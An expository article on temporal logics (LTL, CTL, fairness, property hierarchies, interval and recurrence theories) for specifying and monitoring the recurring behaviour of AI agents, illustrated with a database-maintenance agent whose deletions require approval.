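# Temporal logics for specifying and verifying recurring behaviour of AI agents

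## What does a temporal logic say about an agent?

Temporal logic deals with statements whose truth can change over time. "A backup of the database exists" may be false in the morning and true at noon. Ordinary propositional logic gives each statement a single truth value, so it cannot relate the two moments. Temporal logic adds operators that can, such as "always", "eventually", "until" and "at least once so far". The philosopher Arthur Prior founded the modern subject in the 1950s to study tense. Computer scientists took it up in the 1970s to describe what programs do while they run, and researchers now apply it to AI agents. These are programs that select and carry out actions by themselves. Today, a language model often chooses which software tool the agent calls next.

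Many rules for such agents concern the order of actions rather than any single action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, gives the example that authentication must precede access to data. It defines a safety property of an agent's plan as a temporal-logic formula over the plan's actions and states.

### A maintenance agent and its trace

Suppose a company lets an agent look after its customer database. Four things can happen. The agent makes a copy of the database (backup), it asks a human supervisor for permission to remove old records (request), the supervisor consents (approve), or the agent removes records (delete). The company has two rules: the agent must keep backing up the database, and it may delete records only with approval. Here is one short run:

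0 backup, 1 request, 2 approve, 3 delete, 4 backup, 5 delete, 6 backup

Each entry is an event, one observable occurrence such as a tool call or a message. The whole sequence is a trace. The deletion at step 5 has no approval of its own, and whether it breaks the second rule depends on what "only with approval" means. The phrase is ambiguous in English, and writing the rule as a formula requires choosing one meaning.

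A state is everything that holds at a given moment, such as the contents of the database and the age of the last backup. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977), which brought temporal logic into program verification, described an execution as a sequence of states, each linked to the next by a transition relation that may allow several successors. An agent's log usually lists events instead. This makes little difference to the logic, because formulas refer only to propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step. The proposition "delete" is true at steps 3 and 5 and false elsewhere, while "a backup exists" would be true from step 0 onwards. A labelling function decides which propositions are true at each step of a raw log.

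### The operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds its formulas from propositions with the usual connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and four temporal operators. A formula is true or false at a step *i* of a trace:

- X φ ("next") is true at *i* if φ is true at *i* + 1.
- F φ ("eventually") is true at *i* if φ is true at some step *j* ≥ *i*.
- G φ ("always") is true at *i* if φ is true at every step *j* ≥ *i*.
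- φ U ψ ("until") is true at *i* if ψ is true at some step *j* ≥ *i* and φ is true at every step from *i* up to, but not including, *j*.

Two of the four operators are abbreviations, with F φ standing for "true U φ" and G φ for ¬F¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

The past-time operators mirror these. Standard LTL lacks them, but they are convenient for rules about permission:

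- Y φ ("yesterday") is true at *i* if there is a previous step and φ was true there.
- O φ ("once") is true at *i* if φ was true at some step *j* ≤ *i*.
- H φ ("historically") is true at *i* if φ was true at every step *j* ≤ *i*.
- φ S ψ ("since") is true at *i* if ψ was true at some step *j* ≤ *i* and φ has been true at every step after *j*, up to and including *i*.

All of these except X and Y count the present step, as is customary in computing. Philosophers usually exclude it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) explains. A backup runs at step 6 of the trace and none follows, so F backup is true there on the computing reading and false on the philosophers'. The choice also affects what "until" can express. If "until" is strict, meaning that it excludes the present, the formula "false U φ" says that φ holds later with no instant in between, which on a discrete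 line is exactly X φ. If "until" includes the present, the same formula is equivalent to φ, so LTL needs X as a separate operator.

Standard LTL also assumes infinite traces, but the example stops after seven steps. The clauses work for finite traces if *j* ranges only over steps that exist, which makes X φ false at the last step for every φ. Dantas and colleagues use a finite-trace reading because a plan has a last action.

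### Three formulas on one trace

The first candidate for the deletion rule is G(delete → O approve), which requires that whenever a deletion occurs, an approval has occurred at least once so far. A stricter candidate is G(delete → Y(¬delete S approve)). Its inner part, ¬delete S approve, is true if there has been an approval and no deletion since. The Y operator evaluates this at the step before the deletion, because ¬delete is false at the deletion step. A third formula, G(delete → F backup), requires instead that every deletion is eventually followed by a backup.

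A formula that begins with G is true at step 0 exactly when the part inside the brackets is true at every step.

| Step | Event | O approve | delete → O approve | ¬delete S approve | delete → Y(¬delete S approve) | delete → F backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | backup | false | true | false | true | true |
| 1 | request | false | true | false | true | true |
| 2 | approve | true | true | true | true | true |
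| 3 | delete | true | true | false | true | true |
| 4 | backup | true | true | false | true | true |
| 5 | delete | true | true | false | **false** | true |
| 6 | backup | true | true | false | true | true |

Each conditional is automatically true at steps without a deletion, so only steps 3 and 5 matter. O approve becomes true at step 2 and stays true from then on, so both deletions pass and the trace satisfies the first formula. No later step could violate that formula, because it lets one approval permit every later deletion, which the company probably did not intend.

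The second formula, unlike the first, is false. The deletion at step 3 meets its condition because no other deletion has occurred since the approval at step 2. The deletion at step 5 violates it because the last approval is still the one at step 2, and the deletion at step 3 has occurred since then.

The third formula requires checking the steps after each deletion. The deletion at step 3 is followed by a backup at step 4, and the deletion at step 5 by one at step 6, so the trace satisfies the formula. If the log had ended at step 5, the formula would have been false for that finite trace, although one more backup would have made it true.

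Future-time operators can also express the first rule. The formula ¬delete U approve is true at step 0 because the approval arrives at step 2 and no deletion precedes it. But the formula is slightly too strong, because it is false for an agent that never receives an approval and never deletes anything. Adding that case gives (¬delete U approve) ∨ G ¬delete, which is equivalent to G(delete → O approve) at the start of a trace. The past-time version is shorter and closer to the wording of the rule.

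### Where the operators came from

Prior presented his tense logic in lectures at Oxford in 1955–6 and in a 1957 book, and developed it further in a second book in 1967. He used four operators, P ("it was the case"), F ("it will be the case"), H ("it has always been the case") and G ("it is always going to be the case"). His reasons were philosophical. For instance, he wanted to know whether the truth of a statement about tomorrow is compatible with human freedom. Hans Kamp added "since" and "until" in his 1968 doctoral dissertation, and proved that on continuous linear orderings these two can express every temporal operator definable in first-order logic, which uses explicit variables for instants.

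Prior saw a use for discrete time in describing "the working of a digital computer", but the idea reached computing another way. According to Astarte's history of the subject, *Tense & temporality*, it came through Zohar Manna's work on proving that programs terminate and Rod Burstall's 1974 recasting of that work, which made the connection to temporal operators. Astarte adds that most computer scientists who later argued over the old questions about time did not know that philosophers had already done so. Pnueli knew at least some of the philosophers' work, since he adapted one of his two proof systems from a textbook of tense logic. According to Lamport's *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991), Pnueli's original 1977 version of LTL had only one modality, "forever", and "next", "until" and "since" came into computing later.

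Pnueli proposed specifying a program such as an operating system by its responses over time, for example by requiring that it eventually grant every request. Earlier verification methods assumed that a program stops, and judged it by the relation between its input and output, but an operating system is supposed to keep running. The maintenance agent is also supposed to keep running, because it has to back up a database repeatedly.

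The two traditions share most of their formal structure. In both, a model consists of instants ordered in time, a proposition can be true at one instant and false at another, and a formula is evaluated at a present instant. *The Modal Logic of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1979) translates the terms of modal logic into those of computing. A "possible world" becomes a state of the program, and one state is accessible from another if execution can lead to it from there. The main change in computing is that time proceeds in steps from a first state, and a machine determines which steps are possible.

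### One line or a tree

LTL treats time as a line. A formula is true or false of one trace, and an agent satisfies it if every trace the agent can produce does. A branching-time logic represents all possible continuations as one tree, which forks wherever more than one thing could happen next. Saul Kripke suggested the tree to Prior in a 1958 letter, and Prior then worked out two logics based on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the main branching logics of computer science as variants of these two. In computation tree logic (CTL), the simpler of the variants, a quantifier precedes every temporal operator, with ∀ meaning "on all paths" and ∃ "on some path". *A Survey on Temporal Logics* (Konur, 2010) separates state formulas, evaluated at a point of the tree, from path formulas, evaluated along a branch. The CTL formula ∀G ∃F backup is true of the maintenance agent if, from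 every state it can reach, at least one continuation leads to a backup. An agent that can always make a backup satisfies the formula even if it never makes one. No LTL formula can express that a backup always remains possible, and no single log can establish it, because a log records only the branch the agent took.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a requirement whose every violation is visible in some finite prefix of the trace. G(delete → O approve) is a safety property. If the agent deletes records at step 1 and nobody has approved anything by then, the first two steps of the trace prove the violation, and nothing that happens later can undo it.

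A requirement is a liveness property if every finite trace can be extended to satisfy it. G(delete → F backup) is a liveness property if the run never ends. However long the agent has gone without a backup since its last deletion, it might make one at the next step, so no finite trace refutes the formula. If the backup were due within 24 hours, a finite trace could refute the requirement by showing that 24 hours had passed without one.

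Pnueli had made a similar distinction in 1977 between invariance, a property that holds throughout an execution, and eventuality, where one situation guarantees that another will follow. Some requirements combine safety and liveness. The formula ¬delete U approve requires that no deletion occurs before the first approval (safety) and that an approval does occur (liveness).

An agent that does nothing satisfies the deletion rule. It also satisfies G(delete → F backup), because it never deletes. The company's other rule, that the agent keep backing up, needs a formula that an inactive agent violates. F backup is one, but a single backup satisfies it for good. A formula that requires backups to continue forever has to combine G and F.

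### Three jobs for a formula

The first use of a temporal logic is to specify what an agent should do. Someone choosing between G(delete → O approve) and G(delete → Y(¬delete S approve)) has to decide whether one approval covers all later deletions or only one, and can do so before anyone builds the agent.

A formula can also be proved in advance for every trace that a system can produce. In *Verification of Concurrent Programs*, Manna and Pnueli (1981) developed temporal logic for such proofs about programs with several processes running together. The basic method for proving invariance, which Pnueli set out in 1977, is induction, which means showing that the property holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it. Suppose that the deletion tool runs only while a flag is on, that the flag is off at the start, and that only an approval turns it on. The property to prove is "if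 the flag is on, an approval has occurred". It holds at the start because the flag is off. An approval makes both halves true, and no other event can turn the flag on or erase a past approval. Every deletion therefore has an approval before it, whatever a language model inside the agent produces. The proof depends on the agent being able to reach the records only through the tool.

The remaining use of a formula is to check an actual run. A monitor, a program that reads the trace as it grows, needs to store very little for these rules. The strict one needs only a single bit, which an approval sets and a deletion clears. A deletion that occurs when the bit is already clear is a violation, so on the trace above the monitor would report step 5. Software can still block that deletion if the monitor reads the call before the tool executes it, but not if the monitor reads a log the next morning,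 when the records are gone. With G(delete → F backup), the monitor can report neither success nor failure after step 5, only that a backup is still required.

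## How can a formula say that an action is repeated?

On an infinite trace, the formula GF backup requires the agent to make backups infinitely often. G applies to every step, and F requires a backup at that step or a later one, so no backup can be the last. A requirement of the form GF p is called a recurrence property. It doesn't limit the time between occurrences of p. An agent that leaves one step between its first two backups, then two, then four, and keeps doubling the gap still satisfies GF backup, although the gaps soon become too long to be useful. On a finite trace the formula is weaker still, because it only requires a backup at the last step.

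Swapping the two operators gives FG p, which means that from some step onwards p is true at every step. This form suits propositions about states better than actions, since FG backup would eventually leave the agent no time for anything else. Suppose the company is moving its backups to encrypted storage. FG encrypted allows the encryption to go on and off during the move, as long as it eventually stays on. If it goes on and off forever, the trace satisfies GF encrypted but violates FG encrypted. Each form can also express the negation of the other. For example, a trace violates GF backup exactly when it satisfies FG ¬backup, meaning that the backups eventually stop for good.

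### Responses, counts and renewed permissions

The table gives a formula for each common kind of repetition, with one trace that satisfies it and one that violates it. The notation (a, b)^ω stands for a, b, a, b and so on forever.

| Requirement | Formula | Satisfying trace | Violating trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups never stop | GF backup | (request, backup)^ω | backup, backup, (request)^ω |
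| Deletions stop at some point | FG ¬delete | delete, delete, (backup)^ω | (backup, delete)^ω |
| A backup follows every deletion | G(delete → F backup) | delete, delete, (backup)^ω | backup, (delete)^ω |
| At least two backups | F(backup ∧ XF backup) | backup, request, backup, (request)^ω | backup, (request)^ω |
| At most two deletions | ¬F(delete ∧ XF(delete ∧ XF delete)) | delete, delete, (backup)^ω | delete, delete, delete, (backup)^ω |
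| A backup at every third step and at no other | backup ∧ G(backup → (X¬backup ∧ XX¬backup ∧ XXX backup)) | (backup, request, request)^ω | (backup, request)^ω |
| A new approval for each deletion | G(delete → Y(¬delete S approve)) | (approve, delete)^ω | approve, (delete)^ω |

Under G(delete → F backup), one backup can serve several deletions, since each deletion only needs some backup at a later step. A company that wants a separate backup for each deletion can instead require G(delete → X(¬delete U backup)). After a deletion, the agent then cannot delete again until it has made a backup.

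The counting formulas need X because F includes the present. A single backup satisfies F(backup ∧ F backup), since both occurrences of the proposition can be true at the same step. In F(backup ∧ X F backup), the inner F starts one step later, so the formula requires a second backup. Each additional backup requires another level of nesting. "At most two deletions" is the negation of "at least three deletions".

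Such formulas count steps, which is right for a log of events but wrong for a state that lasts. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, give the example of an elevator that may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the doors opening there. A stay at the floor counts as one arrival, even if it lasts many steps. Their formula therefore describes alternating stretches (away from the floor, at the floor, away, at the floor, away) and lets the count end whenever the doors open. It takes five nested "until" operators, and they use it to show how hard such formulas are to write correctly.

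The last formula in the table is the strict deletion rule, under which approvals do not accumulate. If the supervisor approves twice in a row and the agent then deletes twice in a row, the trace violates the formula, because the first deletion uses up both approvals. Letting the agent save up approvals would require comparing the running totals of approvals and deletions, which LTL cannot do.

### Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy

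F backup and GF backup are both liveness properties, although only the second requires backups to continue. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, proposed a classification that separates them. They start from a set of finite traces and ask how many prefixes of an infinite trace belong to it. Take the set of all finite traces that end with a backup. It yields four properties:

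- If every prefix must belong to the set, the property is G backup, a safety property.
- If at least one prefix must belong to it, the property is F backup, a guarantee property.
- If infinitely many prefixes must belong to it, the property is GF backup, a recurrence property.
- If all but finitely many prefixes must belong to it, the property is FG backup, a persistence property.

The set can contain finite traces of any description, so the four classes are broad. For example, the response formula G(delete → F backup) is a recurrence property. Its set contains the finite traces after which no deletion still needs a backup. If some deletion never gets a backup, it still needs one at the end of every later prefix, so only finitely many prefixes belong to the set. If every deletion gets one, infinitely many prefixes belong. Of the other formulas in the table, "at least two backups" is a guarantee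 property, while the limit on deletions, the backup at every third step and the approval rule are safety properties.

Negation turns a safety property into a guarantee property and a recurrence property into a persistence property, and vice versa. Two further classes cover combinations. George Mason University's lecture slides *Specification Checking* give G q ∨ F p as the standard form of an obligation property and GF p ∨ FG q as that of a reactivity property. In Manna's *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5* (2009), the p and q in such forms may be past-time formulas, so they can refer to everything that has happened up to a given step. The classes are nested, so every safety or guarantee property is also a recurrence property, but people usually name the narrowest class that fits.

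Manna and Pnueli intended the classification as a checklist for finding gaps in specifications. Their example is a specification that forbids two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. If it doesn't also require that every waiting process eventually gets its turn, a program that never lets any process use the resource satisfies it. The company's deletion rule is incomplete in the same way, because it doesn't require backups to continue. Someone who checks whether the system needs a property from each class should notice the missing requirement.

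### Fairness as a formula

Whether the agent can keep making backups depends partly on its surroundings, such as a storage server that is not always reachable. A fairness assumption links the availability of an action to its occurrence. Let "enabled" be true at every step at which a backup is possible. Weak fairness is then

FG enabled → GF backup,

which means that if backups are continuously possible from some point on, the agent makes infinitely many. Strong fairness is

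GF enabled → GF backup,

under which it is enough that backups are possible infinitely often. Suppose the server is reachable at every second step only, and the agent never makes a backup. The trace satisfies weak fairness, because the server never stays reachable, but it violates strong fairness. If the server becomes reachable for good and the agent still makes no backup, the trace violates both.

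Konur lists one-time versions of these two formulas among the standard properties of programs: Gp → Fq ("if p always holds, q holds after some time") and GFp → Fq ("if p repeatedly holds, q holds after some time"). Putting a G in front of each requires it to hold at every step, which gives exactly weak and strong fairness. Weak fairness is a recurrence property because it is equivalent to GF(¬enabled ∨ backup). Strong fairness is equivalent to FG ¬enabled ∨ GF backup, which has the standard form of a reactivity property.

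People who prove things about programs usually assume fairness and derive GF backup from it. That is reasonable for a scheduler, since its programmers can make it fair. But nothing makes a language model eventually choose the backup tool just because the tool stays available, so a proof about an agent built on one depends mostly on the fairness assumption.

### Which patterns people write

The slides from George Mason University call Manna and Pnueli's classification reasonable, but criticize it for making engineers start with the structure of a formula. Dwyer and colleagues sorted specifications by meaning instead. Each of their patterns, such as "response" (one event must always follow another) or "absence" (an event must not occur), comes with ready-made translations into several formal languages. A pattern also has a scope, the part of the run it applies to, such as the whole run or only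 the stretch between two events.

A survey collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, in fields from hardware protocols to avionics and databases, to test whether a few patterns are enough. Of these, 511 (92%) matched a pattern. Response was the most frequent with 245 cases, followed by universality (something holds throughout) with 119 and absence with 85. The requirement "infinitely often P", written in CTL as ∀G ∀F P, appeared 13 times, and a bounded number of occurrences appeared once. So when specifications in this sample required repetition, it was almost always as a response to something else.

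The sample is not neutral, because Dwyer and colleagues, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the 555 specifications. The most frequent categories still ranked in the same order in the specifications written by other people. More concerning, all 139 specifications that Dwyer's group wrote after the pattern system existed fitted a pattern. This may be because the system was complete by then, or because people tend to write specifications that a template makes easy.

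Safety properties are the most common class among pattern templates, but recurrence properties make up a larger share of the specifications used in practice. The documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic, sorts 55 LTL templates from an earlier version of the pattern system into Manna and Pnueli's classes: 37 safety, 12 recurrence, 2 obligation, 2 reactivity, 1 guarantee and 1 persistence. Response over the whole run, which is a recurrence property, accounts for 241 of the 555 collected specifications.

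*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) presents a catalogue of 22 patterns for mobile robots, derived from 245 mission requirements extracted from 306 robotics papers. Its basic surveillance pattern, patrolling, is a conjunction of recurrence properties, such as GF hall ∧ GF office ∧ GF lab. The trace (hall, office, lab)^ω satisfies this formula. The trace hall, office, lab, (hall, lab)^ω violates it because the robot stops visiting the office.

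A variant, "sequenced patrolling", is meant to make the robot visit the rooms one after the other. For two rooms its formula is GF(hall ∧ F office). This is equivalent to GF hall ∧ GF office, since a robot that visits both rooms infinitely often always reaches the office after each visit to the hall. A robot that walks its round backwards therefore also satisfies the formula. Enforcing the order requires an extra constraint such as G(office → X(¬office U hall)), which forbids a return to the office before the next visit to the hall. The catalogue's patterns for ordered patrolling contain constraints of this kind. Past-time operators can also describe a completed round. Manna's slides use them to combine two recurrence properties into one, here GF(office ∧ Y(¬office S hall)), which holds if, infinitely often, the robot is in the office and has visited the hall since it was last in the office.

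Menghi and colleagues could obtain 1,154 of 1,251 existing mission specifications from their patterns, after adding some variants. Plain patrolling matched only one of them, while 318 were "instantaneous reactions" of the form G(p → q). But three of the five scenarios they developed with the robot makers Bosch and PAL Robotics involve some form of patrolling, including a night watch in a shop and a supermarket robot that reports missing goods. Existing specification files may therefore understate how often people want recurring behaviour from robots.

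Their other experiment was about translating English into formulas. Two of the researchers independently assigned patterns to 436 English requirements. In 66 cases at least one of them found the requirement impossible to express with the patterns, and in 102 cases at least one found it ambiguous. Both considered the remaining 268 clear, but they chose the same patterns for only 112 of them. Although a formula has only one meaning, two specialists will often translate the same sentence into different formulas.

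### Every second step

Suppose the company wants an integrity check at every even step of the run and does not care what happens at odd steps. Let p be true at the steps where the agent makes a check. The obvious formula, p ∧ G(p → XXp), is too strong. It requires checks at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, but the part after G applies to odd steps too. If the agent makes an extra check at step 1, the formula also requires checks at steps 3, 5, 7 and every later odd step. A trace with checks only at step 1 and the even steps therefore meets the company's requirement but violates the formula.

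Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, considers another attempt, p ∧ G(p → X¬p) ∧ G(¬p → Xp). This formula forces p to alternate between true and false, so it rejects a trace with a check at every step, even though that trace is acceptable. The "every third step" formula in the table works only because it forbids backups in between, so each backup marks where to start counting to the next. When extra occurrences are allowed, an occurrence no longer reliably marks where to start counting.

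Wolper proved that no LTL formula expresses the requirement that p be true at every even step. Let T(i) be the trace in which p is false at step i and true at every other step. T(4) violates the requirement and T(5) satisfies it. Wolper showed that a formula containing n "next" operators (X) has the same truth value on every T(i) with i > n. A formula with three X's therefore cannot distinguish T(4) from T(5), and one with a million X's cannot distinguish T(1,000,001) from T(1,000,002).

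The proof is an induction over the structure of the formula:

- The proposition p is true at the start of every T(i) with i > 0, so its truth value does not depend on i. Connectives such as "not" and "and" preserve this independence.
- X φ is true on T(i) exactly when φ is true on T(i − 1), because removing the first step moves the gap one step closer. Since φ contains one X fewer, the induction hypothesis covers it.
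- G φ requires φ on T(i), T(i − 1) and so on down to T(0), and then on the trace where p is always true. By the hypothesis, φ has the same value on all of these down to T(n + 1). The remaining traces are the same whatever i was, so i makes no difference.
- For φ U ψ the argument is similar. Both parts keep constant values until the gap is n + 1 steps away, and what happens from there on does not depend on where the trace began.

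X reaches a fixed number of steps ahead, while G, F and U reach arbitrarily far but cannot distinguish odd distances from even ones. By the same argument, LTL cannot express "p at every m-th step, anything in between" for any m ≥ 2. Adding past-time operators does not help. By Kamp's result, as Wolper cites it, LTL expresses exactly what first-order logic can express about the order of the steps, and first-order logic can already define those operators.

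Someone who controls the log can avoid the problem by having the labelling function add a proposition "even" that is true at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. The requirement then becomes G(even → p), which is ordinary LTL. Wolper also shows how to introduce such a proposition within the formula, which begins "there is a proposition q that alternates, and p is true whenever q is". Deciding whether formulas with this kind of quantification are satisfiable is nonelementary in general, meaning that no fixed stack of exponentials bounds the computing time. *From Church and Prior to PSL* (Vardi, 2008) gives an equivalent formula in monadic second-order logic, which Alonzo Church considered as a language for traces in 1963.

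Another approach adds a second, coarser time scale. Franceschet and Montanari (2003), in *Temporalized logics and automata for time granularity*, study logics in which each instant of one scale divides into several instants of a finer one. If there are two scales and each coarse instant divides into two steps, "every even step" means the first step of every coarse instant. The two researchers developed these logics for systems such as a hydroelectric plant, where the reservoir level changes over days and the control devices react within microseconds.

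### Regular expressions

The requirement is easy to write as a regular expression, the notation programmers use for text patterns. Wolper writes it as (p; true)^ω, which means a step where p holds, then any step, repeated forever. He extended temporal logic with an operator for every right-linear grammar, a kind of grammar that describes the same patterns as regular expressions. *Reasoning about infinite computation paths* describes an equivalent extension with one operator for every nondeterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that may have several possible moves for the same input.

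Linear dynamic logic puts the regular expressions directly into the formulas. It has two operators. [ρ]φ is true if φ holds after every stretch of the trace that matches the expression ρ, and ⟨ρ⟩φ is true if φ holds after at least one such stretch. The company's requirement is

[(true; true)*] p.

The expression "true; true" matches any two steps, and the star allows any number of repetitions, including none. The matches therefore end at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, where p must be true. The formula does not restrict the steps in between. Using k copies of "true" instead of two requires p to be true at every k-th step. The LTL operators G and F are special cases: Gφ is [true*]φ and Fφ is ⟨true*⟩φ, so GF backup becomes [true*]⟨true*⟩backup.

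In theory, the added power makes it little harder to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. This problem is PSPACE-complete for LTL, which means that an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the length of the formula, and that it is as hard as any problem that can be solved this way. Wolper showed that the problem stays in the same class for his extended logic, and the same is true of linear dynamic logic. But rules are harder to write in these logics, because people have to get regular expressions right as well as temporal operators, and most pattern catalogues and tools offer them LTL templates.

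### Counting up to a limit and beyond it

LTL can express a rule such as "at most 100 deletions before the next audit", but the formula needs about a hundred levels of nesting. Counting LTL lets a formula attach the number directly to a temporal operator. This makes the formula much shorter but the logic no more expressive, because nested operators can replace any fixed number. Like LTL, Counting LTL cannot express "p at every even step", because no fixed number captures an alternation that goes on forever. Konur reports that satisfiability and model checking for LTL with counting are EXPSPACE-complete, so they can need memory exponential in the length of the formula, though the shorter formulas partly offset this. Counting within a stretch of clock time is harder to provide for. *Expressiveness of Metric modalities for continuous time* (Hirshfeld and Rabinovich, 2007) proves that over the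 real line no finite set of operators can express all the counting operators.

None of these logics can express rules that compare two totals. The textbook example is a program that must release a resource as many times as it has acquired it. The corresponding rule for the maintenance agent lets it save up approvals, but forbids it from having made more deletions than it has received approvals at any point. The trace approve, approve, delete, delete obeys this rule, and the trace approve, delete, delete violates it.

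No finite automaton can check this rule. Suppose one with N states could, and it reads N + 1 logs containing 0, 1, and so on up to N approvals. There are more logs than states, so two of the logs, with i and j approvals where i < j, leave the automaton in the same state. If j deletions are then added to each, the log with j approvals still obeys the rule and the log with i approvals breaks it, but the automaton accepts both or rejects both. Linear dynamic logic cannot express the rule either, because it expresses exactly the properties that finite automata can recognise on infinite traces.

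An ordinary program can check the rule that deletions never outnumber approvals by keeping one integer. It adds one at every approval, subtracts one at every deletion, and reports a violation if the integer falls below zero. Reasoning about such rules in advance is harder, because the standard methods translate a formula into a finite automaton, which cannot keep an unbounded count. If the company allows at most ten unused approvals at a time, the integer takes only eleven values and these methods work again.

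Bollig, Decker and Leucker (2012) defined frequency LTL, in which the left side of "until" need only be true at a given fraction of the steps, so a rule can require, say, that backups succeed 95% of the time. They proved that satisfiability is undecidable for this logic, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every formula whether any trace satisfies it. If a company wrote rules that contradicted one another, no general procedure would be certain to detect the contradiction. Computing the percentage for an existing log, however, takes only two counters and a division.

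## How are recurring actions described when they take time?

In LTL, a backup is either true or false at a step, but copying a large database takes time, and other things can happen during the copy. Suppose the maintenance agent starts a backup at 1:00, deletes some records at 1:20 and finishes the backup at 1:40, and nothing else happens that night. The run satisfies G(delete → F backup) if the log records the backup when it ends, but not if the log records it when it starts. Even a run that satisfies the formula may leave a copy that mixes tables from before and after the deletion.

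The alternative is to use intervals, stretches of time with a beginning and an end, as the basic objects. "Backup" is then an event type, which may occur over 1:00–1:40 tonight and over another interval tomorrow. Intervals are still the less common choice in some fields. In *Formalisation of Action with Durations in Answer Set Programming*, Tignon (2021) observes that most work on time in that form of logic programming treats events as instantaneous, which does not suit problems such as timetabling university lectures.

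### Allen's relations

In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen listed thirteen ways two time intervals can be related. For example, one interval could be a deletion job that runs from time a to time b, and the other a backup that runs from c to d.

| Relation of the job to the backup | Condition |
|---|---|
| before | b < c |
| meets | b = c |
| overlaps | a < c < b < d |
| starts | a = c and b < d |
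| during | c < a and b < d |
| finishes | c < a and b = d |
| equals | a = c and b = d |

The first six have inverses, such as "after" for "before" and "contains" for "during", which brings the total to thirteen. Exactly one of these thirteen relations holds between any two intervals. In the example above, the deletion happens during the backup.

Allen's reasoning method combines known relations to derive new ones. If the job is before the backup and the backup is before an audit, the job is before the audit. Other combinations leave several possibilities. If the job is before a backup that runs during the night shift, the job may be before the shift, meet it, overlap it, start it or fall during it. The relations are qualitative, so they don't specify how long a backup takes or how much time separates it from the next one.

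### Why an event can happen again

The difference between states and events becomes precise once intervals are available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two axioms in Allen's style, where In(i′, i) means that i′ is a proper part of i:

- Holds(s, i) ∧ In(i′, i) → Holds(s, i′)
- Occurs(e, i) ∧ In(i′, i) → ¬Occurs(e, i′)

If the database is encrypted from 1:00 to 6:00, it is also encrypted from 1:00 to 2:00. But if a backup occurs from 1:00 to 1:40, only part of it occurs from 1:00 to 1:20.

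This is why an event can occur again immediately while a state merely continues. A backup from 1:00 to 1:40 and another from 1:40 to 2:20 are two backups, but two adjacent stretches of encryption are one longer stretch. A state can return after a gap, but then each whole stretch of encryption, with its beginning and end, is counted as an event. "Again" also applies only to types. Galton (2015) points out in *Outline of a Formal Theory of Processes and Events* that an individual event is unique, so "it happened again" must mean that another event of the same type occurred.

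Linguists use "aspect" for the contrast between presenting an action as a completed whole ("the agent backed up the database") and as under way ("the agent was backing up the database"). Galton's *The Logic of Aspect* (1984) builds this contrast into a formal system, Event Logic, which extends Prior's tense logic. Galton argues that the two belong to different logical categories. A description of a state is true or false at each moment, but the name of an event type needs an operator to turn it into something that can be true or false.

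Galton (2005), in *Eventualities*, writes two such operators as Perf and Prog. The perfect, Perf backup, is true at a time if a backup has been completed by then. It behaves like O applied to the end of a backup, so it cannot show whether the agent has made more than one. The progressive, Prog backup, is true at a time t if a backup is in progress at t. The natural definition requires a backup to occur over some interval that begins before t and ends after t.

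Galton considers the progressive the most problematic part of the subject. For example, "He is building a house", from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect*, can be true of a man who never finishes, but the natural definition makes it false because no complete house-building occurs. Similarly, if the server crashes at 1:30, before the backup finishes, the definition implies that the agent was not "backing up" at 1:20, which nobody could have known at the time. A monitor needs a condition it can evaluate immediately, such as "a backup has started and has not ended or crashed since".

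In his 2015 paper, Galton describes a process, rep(E), in which events of type E keep occurring, each soon enough after the last. How soon is soon enough depends on the event and the time scale. An agent that makes a backup every night is repeatedly backing up on the scale of a month, but not on the scale of an afternoon. Occurrences of "E₁ followed by E₂" can also be counted in more than one way. Suppose two deletions occur and then two backups. If any deletion can pair with any later backup, there are four occurrences of "deletion followed by backup". Galton's stricter definition pairs only the second deletion with the first backup, which leaves one occurrence. Under this definition, however, the meaning of a sequence of three events can depend on which two are combined first.

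### Traffic lights and Tuesdays

In *Reasoning about recurrence*, Koomen (1991) developed a theory of recurrence based on Allen's intervals. Its main example is a planner that has to find a route past a traffic light. The light's colour on arrival is unknown, but the planner can infer from the light's recurring phases that a red light will turn green and that the route is feasible.

The theory first needs a way to count phases. A light that is red for a minute is also red over every part of that minute, which gives infinitely many red intervals. Koomen therefore uses maximal truth: "red" is maximally true over an interval if it is true over that interval and over no longer or overlapping one. Akinkunmi (2017), in *The Problem of Coincidence in A Theory of Temporal Multiple Recurrence*, turns one of Koomen's axioms into a definition of recurrence. Something is recurrently true over an interval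 if

- it is maximally true over the whole interval, or
- it is maximally true over an initial part and recurrently true over the rest.

The definition divides the interval into occurrences that follow one another without gaps. Each occurrence can itself be a sequence, such as red followed by green. If this sequence recurs over an interval, a driver who meets a red light during it can infer that the light will turn green before the current period ends. A log of the whole interval can refute the claim that the sequence recurs over it, for example if the light went dark between two periods, whereas no finite part of an infinite trace can refute GF green. Nightly backups have gaps between them, so in this theory the sequence "backup, pause" recurs, rather than the backup alone.

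"Every Tuesday" describes a different kind of recurrence, which Akinkunmi attributes to Feng Pan's work on time in natural language. The occurrences can have gaps between them, and the calendar determines when they fall. The days of the week recur in Koomen's sense, and a rule can refer to them by requiring that every Tuesday contain a backup. The agent can still choose when on Tuesday to run it, so consecutive backups could finish anywhere from just over six to almost eight days apart. Months are less convenient because they differ in length.

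### Five days of work and three of maintenance

A planner often has to deal with two recurring sequences at once. Akinkunmi's coincidence problem is to determine whether a given phase of one sequence ever overlaps a given phase of the other. In one of his examples, a driver needs a green light while a gate is open, and the gate shuts for fifteen minutes at the start of every hour. In another, a factory machine works for five days and then needs three days of maintenance, but the engineer isn't available on Wednesdays, so the planner needs to know whether maintenance will ever fall on a Wednesday.

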